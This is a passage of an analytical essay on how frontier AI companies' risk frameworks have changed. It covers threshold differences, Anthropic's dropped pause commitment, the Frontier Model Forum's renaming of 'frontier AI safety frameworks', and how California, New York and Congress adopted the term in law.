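Even where the members name the same danger, their thresholds differ. A model reaches Microsoft's highest level for autonomy if it can fully automate AI research and development "at a fraction of human labor costs". It reaches Google's top threshold if it can replace any of Google's research teams working on AI capabilities at roughly comparable cost. A model that did the work of Google's researchers for the cost of their salaries would reach Google's threshold but not Microsoft's.

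The Forum deserves some credit for this convergence. Microsoft cites the Forum's report on risks and thresholds as one it learns from, and Google links to the Forum's technical reports alongside METR's work and other companies' documents. But the law also played a large part. Microsoft's change log describes the revision as an update following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and new laws in California and New York. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The new document includes harmful manipulation and loss of control, the two risks that Microsoft had added. Because both companies included these risks soon after the same laws, the similarity is poor evidence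 of voluntary consensus.

The members' policies on halting development have diverged. Anthropic, which published the first such policy, rewrote it in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, called this the policy's most significant update yet. The previous version committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The news outlet Firstpost reported that the company had dropped this commitment, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

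The person who led the work on the new policy defended the change in an online post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The author pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

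The defence is accurate about the text, and it shows that readers could learn little from METR's count about how firm a commitment was. In December 2025 Anthropic had full marks for its commitments to halt both development and deployment. Two months later it no longer made either promise in the same form. The edition of its policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 opens with Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Microsoft published a revision in the same month as Anthropic's rewrite and kept its promise to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, until it can do so.

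## The change of name and the response outside the Forum

In mid-2025 the Forum shortened its name for these documents from "frontier AI safety frameworks" to "frontier AI frameworks", and within months California wrote the shorter name into law. The law also adopted much of what the Forum's members were already doing, but the known drafting history doesn't establish that lawmakers got the term from the Forum.

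### Dropping "safety"

The Frontier Model Forum published its first technical report on 22 April 2025, in a series titled "Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks". That day's announcement abbreviated the name to "FAISFs" but also called the same documents "frontier AI frameworks". The longer and shorter names appear again in consecutive sentences of the conclusion to the Forum's biosafety brief of 12 May. By 18 June, the Forum had settled on the shorter name. Its second technical report belongs to a series called "Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks", although a note beside the title still describes the series as being about "frontier AI safety frameworks".

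The Forum renamed its workstream at about the same time. In April 2025 it was still called the "Safety Frameworks Workstream", but the later version of the page is titled *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*. The Forum also changed the text of the page. "Robust safety practices" became "robust safety and security practices", "comprehensive safety frameworks" became "comprehensive risk management frameworks", and "metrics for safety assessments" became "metrics for capability assessments". The Forum missed, or chose to leave, two references to "safety frameworks" further down.

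In its annual report of December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum used the new name for two briefs it had originally published with "Safety" in the title. It listed the November 2024 brief as "Components of Frontier AI Frameworks" and the February 2025 brief as "Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks". It still described the workstream largely in the old words, including "comprehensive safety frameworks".

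The Forum also rewrote the April 2025 announcement. A copy from December 2025 still has the acronym. A copy from 20 March 2026, in Longterm Wiki's *Technical Report Series on Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, has "frontier AI frameworks" instead and omits "Safety" from the title, but keeps the original date. Readers of the new version could easily think that the Forum had used the shorter name from the start. The Forum kept the original title in its list of publications until at least September 2026.

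The Forum does not appear to have explained the change, so any account of its reasons is a guess. It may have wanted a shorter name. Only two of the six members, Amazon and Google, had "safety" in the titles of their frameworks, and Meta already called its document the Frontier AI Framework.

The edits to the workstream page suggest that the Forum also wanted to make security more prominent. In the annual report, it called the frameworks "a new risk management instrument", language that would be familiar to people in banking or nuclear regulation.

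Politics may also have influenced the change of name. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In early June, about two weeks before the Forum's second technical report, the US government renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Forum works closely with both governments and almost certainly noticed. But it kept "safety" in its mission statement and in the titles of its briefs on safety evaluations, so it was not avoiding the word altogether. Convenience and the greater emphasis on security seem more likely reasons.

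The new name is less informative, since a newcomer could take a "frontier AI framework" for a software toolkit. But the word "safety" implied a broader scope than these documents have, because they deal with only a few severe risks.

### Other names for the same documents

METR has called the documents "frontier AI safety policies" since August 2024. In its brief that November, the Frontier Model Forum quoted the title of METR's comparison as "common elements of frontier AI safety frameworks", although the title had "Policies". This looks like a slip, as the Forum gave the title correctly the following April. The two words differ a little in ordinary use, because people expect an organisation to follow its policy, while a framework may only organise its thinking. But METR didn't insist on the distinction, and called the policies "the frameworks" when it summarised their contents.

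Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson used the Forum's original phrase in the title of a February 2025 paper, *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which the Forum cited in its April announcement. Some people outside the Forum were therefore using the phrase when the Forum dropped it.

The think tank CSIS uses the older, plainer term "safety framework". Its *Toward a Federal Framework* gives that name to the first of four elements common to state and international rules on frontier AI. The term covers both a "safety and security protocol" and any comparable framework.

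The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also uses the term "Framework", short for "Safety and Security Framework". According to the excerpts that METR collected, companies that sign the code must keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art" and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. They have to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks. A framework that satisfies the code could therefore remain largely confidential, whereas the Forum has always used its term for documents that companies publish.

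### The wording of American laws

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as a bill that would make large developers publish a "safety and security protocol". Amendments of 5 September introduced the term "frontier AI framework", eleven weeks after the Forum's June report.

The committee's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the new term among changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The changes also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Those concerns explain why the bill's duties were reduced, but not why the new term was chosen.

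SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". This definition does not obviously come from the Forum either. It keeps the word "protocols" from the earlier bill and is closer to Anthropic's 2023 description of its Responsible Scaling Policy than to the Forum's definitions.

Supporters and opponents of the amended bill had not adopted its term. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the floor vote, reproduces letters from both sides. Anthropic, a Forum member that supported the bill, wrote that it would require companies to publish "safety frameworks". Three business groups that opposed the bill unless amended wrote about "the AI Safety Framework". The bill's drafters may have taken their wording from the Forum or from the title of Meta's document, but "frontier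 AI" and "framework" were both common by then, so they could also have combined them independently.

The companies' influence is easier to see in the bill's substance. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as examples. All four companies belong to the Forum. The bill's requirements also overlap heavily with the Forum's five components.

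| The Forum's component | Corresponding provisions of SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | The law itself defines catastrophic risk: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds |
| Capability and risk thresholds | The developer describes how it sets thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them |
| Capability and risk assessment | It describes its use of outside assessors and how it assesses the risks of using models internally |
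| Risk mitigation | It describes its safeguards, how it reviews them before deployment or extensive internal use, and how it secures unreleased model weights |
| Risk governance | It describes its internal governance, reviews the framework every year, and publishes material changes with a justification within 30 days |

The law is stricter about governance than the Forum's November 2024 brief. A developer must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The framework must also cover internal use, which the Forum's wording on "public deployment" left out.

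The committee explained that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to say "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A company could therefore have a frontier AI framework under California law without promising to hold back a dangerous model. The Forum had treated that promise as a central commitment and described it as present in every existing framework.

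California's term also applies to fewer companies. A developer has to publish a framework only if its annual revenue is above $500 million and it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Magic, the start-up whose policy the Forum counted among its twelve frameworks, would probably not have to publish one. The business groups objected to the revenue test, arguing that small companies can build risky models too, and cited China's DeepSeek.

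New York lawmakers changed their wording in much the same way, and their immediate model was clearly California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. At that point the law required a written "safety and security protocol", according to JD Supra. Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely tracking California's law in many respects. According to Davis Polk's summary, the final text requires large developers to publish and follow "frameworks" from January 2027, though Hochul still spoke of "safety and transparency protocols".

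The term has since reached Congress. In June 2026 Trahan and Obernolte released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares its requirements with those of the states. In July Obernolte followed the draft with a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). PolicyRisk reports that the bill would require companies above certain thresholds to publish a "Frontier AI Framework" and undergo annual outside audits. The bill would define catastrophic risk with the same figures as California, 50 people or $1 billion, so its model is more likely to be state law than the Forum's reports.

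### Who pioneered the frameworks

METR says it introduced the concept in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the Forum's claim to "a key role in pioneering" the frameworks. The Forum's own history agrees better with METR's account. In June 2025 the Forum wrote that the frameworks had emerged in late 2023, and it credited Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and METR's primer.

The claim is easier to defend if "pioneering" includes the later work of turning a few companies' documents into general guidance. The Forum has told developers what to put in a framework and published five technical reports on how to apply one, whereas METR describes its comparison as "descriptive, not prescriptive".

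### Objections to industry's terms and standards

Most criticism of the Forum and its members concerns the power of companies to set standards, and would apply whatever they called their documents. In *The harms of terminology* (2024), Gina Helfrich objects to the term "frontier AI", which is part of the Forum's phrase. She argues that it feeds hype and draws attention towards hypothetical catastrophes and away from the harm that AI already does. The Forum's change of name does not address this objection, since it removed "safety" and kept "frontier AI".

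A defender of the phrase could reply that it did not come from industry alone, since two governments brokered the Seoul text, which put "frontier AI" and "safety framework" together. This is only a partial answer, because the founding companies had put "frontier" in the Forum's name ten months earlier. The Forum has a better reply on the substance, which is that it presents the frameworks as an extra layer of scrutiny for the most severe risks, on top of company policies that cover a much wider range. The quality of those policies is open to question, but a narrow framework doesn't prevent a company from having them.

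Wei and colleagues raised a broader concern in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an interview study of regulatory capture, which occurs when an industry bends regulation towards its own interests. Fifteen of the 17 experts they interviewed named agenda-setting as a way for AI companies to gain influence. This can include setting the default standards that regulators later start from. The study was about AI policy in general, so it is not evidence that the Forum's phrase has led to regulatory capture.

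SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, but that clause does not specify who decides when the industry has reached a consensus. The Forum is an obvious source, since it publishes best practices and often describes them as a consensus. A company could cite guidance it helped write as the standard for its own conduct. However, the clause only requires the company to describe its approach, and it also mentions national and international standards.

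The Forum can answer that outsiders help to shape its guidance. According to its annual report, it held meetings of internal and external biosafety experts every two months, and these informed three of its briefs. It consulted people from universities, government and industry on its biosafety thresholds. Such experts can catch mistakes and bring in knowledge that companies lack, but advising the Forum does not give them control over the guidance. The Forum did not name the participants in the thresholds discussions, and the thresholds in the brief's appendix all come from its six members.

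The Frontier Model Forum can also point to its caveats in its defence. In November 2024 it called its list of components preliminary and allowed for other approaches. It also wrote that any method of assessment that rigorously links evidence to conclusions about safety "may be equally valid". By June 2025 it was saying that decisions about acceptable trade-offs between risks and benefits required "inclusive public discourse". These caveats are sensible, and they make it hard to accuse the Forum of presenting its guidance as the final word. The guidance could still become the default, because a busy official looking for a list of components may well copy the five headings and omit the caveats.

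When the Forum launched in 2023, critics said the companies were trying to regulate themselves. That criticism is somewhat weaker now that California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. However, the developer still writes the framework and can change it if it publishes and justifies the change, so it may be able to lawfully remove a commitment it finds inconvenient. Anthropic argued in its letter that, without the law, companies could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes. The law makes such reductions visible, which may deter some companies, but it sets no minimum level of safety.

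A proposal in *Lawfare* would let the industry keep writing rules, but under government supervision. This would use the companies' technical knowledge, which is the best argument for involving them, while giving someone outside the industry the power to reject a weak standard. The FRONTIER Act, as PolicyRisk describes it, would move toward this arrangement by using licensed independent verifiers. Companies would still write their own frameworks, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
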